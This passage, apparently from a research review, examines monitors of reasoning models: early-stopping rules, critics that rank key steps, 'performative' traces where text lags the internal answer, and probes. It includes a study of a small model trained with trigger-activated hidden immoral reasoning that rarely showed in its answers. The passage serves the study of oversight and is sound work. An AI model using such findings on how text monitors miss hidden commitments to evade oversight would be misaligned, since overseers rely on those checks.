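With early stopping, these errors reduce accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final answer" prediction kept 89 per cent of its usual accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row kept 98 per cent and saved 26 per cent. On logic puzzles, however, early stopping reduced accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent and saved only 6 per cent of the tokens.

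### Stable answers from unfinished reasoning

A simpler running monitor forces an answer at regular intervals and stops the model when the last few answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on saved traces, so the monitor couldn't affect the reasoning. The table shows the results as more answers were required to agree.

| Answers that must agree | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
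|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

Waiting longer reduced false alarms up to a point but used up most of the savings. With 12 answers, the rule stopped 216 traces on an answer that the model later abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In only 16 cases, stopping preserved a correct answer that the model would have lost.

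Mo and colleagues also worded the request for an answer in two ways at the same point in each trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16 per cent of the time in the final third. Early forced answers therefore depend partly on how the researcher asks, which is a problem for any study that uses them to find the point where a model commits to an answer.

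A rival method called DEER, which checks the model's confidence in a trial answer at reasoning boundaries, lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy at a saving of 28 per cent, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0. DEER differs from the agreement rules in both what it measures and when it checks, so its advantage may not come only from checking at boundaries. Running the same confidence check at arbitrary points would show how much the boundaries contribute.

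Deciding when to stop a model requires estimating whether more reasoning would improve its answer, as well as what its current answer is. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now with the chance that it will be right if the model continues. Forced answers provide an estimate of the first chance, and rollouts provide an estimate of the second. Stopping improves accuracy only if the first is higher. If they are 70 and 90 per cent, stopping lowers accuracy by 20 points, even if the current answer looks stable.

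### Finding the important steps from the text

A person or a language model could also read the trace and pick out the steps worth checking. Du and colleagues tested this by asking language models to rate how much each step changed the chance of the eventual answer, then comparing the ratings with the changes measured from rollouts. Only about 2 per cent of steps had a clear effect. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect judge couldn't have matched them exactly, so the researchers also estimated the highest score realistically possible.

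The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of this ceiling on one group of problems and a sixth of it on another. Larger judges did better, so the strongest current models might narrow the gap.

Training critic models for the task helped, mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. On a scale where random ranking scores about 0.02, the trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong responses, about half the ceiling. On correct responses, they scored only 0.07 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Part of the difference may come from steps that just contain a wrong answer, which are easy to recognise.

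Suppose we had 1,000 steps, 20 of which mattered, and time to inspect only the five that a critic ranked highest. About three of the five would matter in wrong responses, but usually one or none would in correct responses. Either way, we would miss at least 17 of the 20.

A monitor that checks results at stage boundaries can't rely on a reader to choose the boundaries that matter, because the text of the model's reasoning may not contain enough information to identify them. A step's effect depends on what the model would probably have done without it, and the text records only what the model did.

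### When the text lags behind the answer

The text can also reveal the model's answer late. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read the text and could decline to name an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the second model matched them only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

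To measure the lag, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the trace. A difference of 0 means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the lag was smaller on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions but did not disappear.

In one history question, the probe's confidence was above 90 per cent from the start and did not change as DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". Some of the measured lag arises because the text reader had to judge whether the model had committed to an answer in writing, while the probe only had to predict the answer. A model may also strongly favour one answer and still be able to change it if a check finds a mistake.

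Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred 0.045 times per step in ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces, but 0.020 times in traces where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. Their timing relative to shifts in the probe's estimate was inconsistent. Reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, while such moments tended to come before them for GPT-OSS. The results also changed with the size of the time window. A monitor can therefore treat "wait" as weak evidence of uncertainty, but not as a marker of when the answer changed.

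Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the lag step by step in nine open models. They used the logit lens to estimate the model's internal probability of the correct answer and checked whether it had appeared in the text yet. A step counted as aligned if the internal probability was above 0.3 and the answer had appeared, or if neither was true. On average, 61.9 per cent of steps were aligned. The figure ranged from 92 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of knowledge questions to 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

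In 58 per cent of the mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed during the step. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text the model produces after it has settled on an answer. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy changed by only −0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. This is good evidence that many of the steps contribute little to the answer.

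The 61.9 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because it concerns only the correct answer. A model that settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one would count as perfectly aligned. The text check also counts any appearance of the correct answer, so mentioning it as one possibility looks the same as choosing it.

Three language models that read only the text gave a different label to 82 per cent of the mismatches they inspected. They usually chose "premature convergence", meaning that the model settled on the answer at least two steps before writing it. But the categories overlap heavily, and a model that settles early will often go on to write unnecessary steps. Some of the differing labels may therefore describe different aspects of the same event.

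Probes can mistime a model's decision, because they may detect a word the model is about to write instead of an answer it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. In responses that reached the right answer, they applied probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer at the same position, succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6 per cent.

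The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on multiple-choice questions, with a probe that read the whole preceding trace. The final answer was then much easier to detect than the next candidate. Since the model, task and probe all changed, we can't tell which of them mattered. The second setting is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used, so the result doesn't overturn their findings, but it means high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of commitment. Dalton recommends comparing a probe's readings with the model's forced answers, checking whether the readings persist, and testing them with interventions.

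### Reasoning with no text to read

When a model reasons in hidden vectors, monitors have to rely on its hidden states or its final answer. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model with planted immoral reasoning that did not always show in its answers. Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of six successive hidden vectors to recognise this reasoning, using cases where the answers did differ, and then tested the probes on cases where the answers were nearly always acceptable.

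| Hidden vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (chance is 50%) | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

A monitor that checked only at the end of the reasoning would have done little better than chance. Ramjee suggests that the model plans early and then moves towards an acceptable answer, so monitors should concentrate on the first vectors. A running estimate would then be better than a single check at the last boundary.

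However, the probes may have detected something simpler, the lingering influence of the special token in the prompt that switched on the planted reasoning in both the training and the test cases. That influence would also be strongest in the first vector. To check this, researchers could train the model with another special token that has no effect on its reasoning and see whether the probes respond to it.

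With an accuracy of 89.4 per cent, the probe would also raise many false alarms if bad reasoning were rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces contained bad reasoning and the probe were equally accurate on good and bad traces, it would catch about 89 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 1,050 of the good ones.

### Steering and pruning with regimes

Harrasse and colleagues fitted regimes to a reasoning model, then used them to steer the base model it came from. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime closest to the base model's hidden state and looked up which regime usually came next in the reasoning model. They then pushed the hidden state in the direction that would make that regime more likely.

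If p(k) is the usual probability that regime *k* comes next, and k* is the most likely one, the steered probability of k* is

q(k*) = p(k*)e^β / [p(k*)e^β + 1 − p(k*)].

With β = 8, the value they used, a probability of 80 per cent becomes 99.99 per cent. They took the direction of the push from the difference between the next states predicted with and without this change.

They tested the method on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the model solved 22 to 60 per cent of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and problem set. The unsteered score was zero only because the researchers had selected problems with that score. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, and it then has a 57 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in eight new attempts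 without steering. The reported results include neither a fresh run without steering nor a run with random pushes of the same size, so we can't tell how much the regimes helped.

It's also unclear whether the steering moved the base model through a sequence of stages. The reasoning models stayed in the same regime from one sentence to the next about 80 per cent of the time, so the most likely next regime was usually the current one. Most steering interventions may therefore have kept the base model in its current regime.

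Harrasse and colleagues also used regimes to choose between unfinished traces. Their method generates four openings, each a quarter of the allowed length, and scores them partly by how much time they spend in regimes associated with wrong answers. It continues the best opening, generates some new traces and picks a final answer by a fixed rule. The method beat self-consistency, which takes a vote among complete traces, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the other, accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, and the largest, 12.5 points, came from a set of only 21 problems.

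Prefix pruning shows that the regime-based score has some practical value, but pruning doesn't alter the reasoning inside any trace. The score also uses information that a simple vote doesn't use, about which regimes led to correct answers in the past. A fairer comparison would give the same information to a probe that doesn't assume regimes.

Both experiments differ from the label-shuffling test, in which Harrasse and colleagues applied each regime's rule to the wrong sentences. That test changed only the statistical description of traces the model had already written. It shows that the fitted rules differ, but it can't show that changing a regime would change the model's reasoning or answer.

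### When to make an edit

If edits should come before the model commits to an answer, there may be little time to make them. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8 per cent of cases, the eventual wrong option was already ahead by the middle of the trace and stayed ahead at every later check. An edit at the midpoint would come after commitment in those cases, though it might still reverse the answer.

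Sometimes any point in the reasoning trace may be too late to intervene. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from one task on which a model gave an answer that contradicted the premise in 85 to 100 per cent of runs. A readout of the model's hidden state already favoured that answer before the model had written an answer. The paper argues for detecting such early commitment instead of auditing the reasoning afterwards. An intervention would then have to change the prompt or the hidden states at the start.

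How researchers test an edit also affects how important its timing seems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of reasoning tended to take the answer from the text instead of working through the steps again. Changing an early step can then look harmless because the original answer remains at the end. When the researchers cut the chains short, the correct answer was rarely available after the first step, so the later steps had helped produce it. To test an edit properly, researchers should delete everything after it and let the model continue from there.

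### Does a successful edit show that a stage exists?

An edit can change the answer whether or not the model works in stages. In the cascade model, changing any level affects the levels after it, and in the drift-diffusion model, a push towards one threshold makes the answer tied to it more likely. In experiments by Hamilos and colleagues, activating dopamine cells made mice lick sooner, even though the dopamine signal seemed to ramp up gradually.

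Some edits succeed almost by construction. Li and colleagues removed from the hidden state the direction that the output step uses to score the correct answer. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases, with the strongest effect in the late layers. Because the output depends directly on that direction, the result is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The test covered only 20 problems in this model, and the researchers reported the result for the most effective of four edit strengths.

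The timing of an edit's effect is more informative, but it can also mislead. An edit to one stage that works equally well at any time before a boundary, and not at all afterwards, would suggest a real boundary, but the basic drift-diffusion model predicts the same pattern. In that model, adding a given amount of evidence has the same effect at any time before the threshold is reached and no effect afterwards. In a leaky accumulator, by contrast, the effect of evidence added early would mostly have faded by the time of the decision.

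Researchers should vary the size of an edit as well as its timing. If a stage passes on a definite item, edits should have no effect until they are large enough to change that item. Under graded flow, each increase in size should shift the probabilities a little. Averaging over traces could hide this difference, so researchers would need many rollouts from the same point in a single trace.

Researchers should also measure more than the final answer. In the bank-transfer example, an edit that corrects the model's reading of a rule should change how it applies that rule, but not how carefully it checks its work. A second edit should be able to change the checking without changing the reading. If both edits work this way, the two parts are separately modifiable in Sternberg's sense. Showing that they are also stages would require evidence that the model finishes reading the rule before it starts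 applying it.
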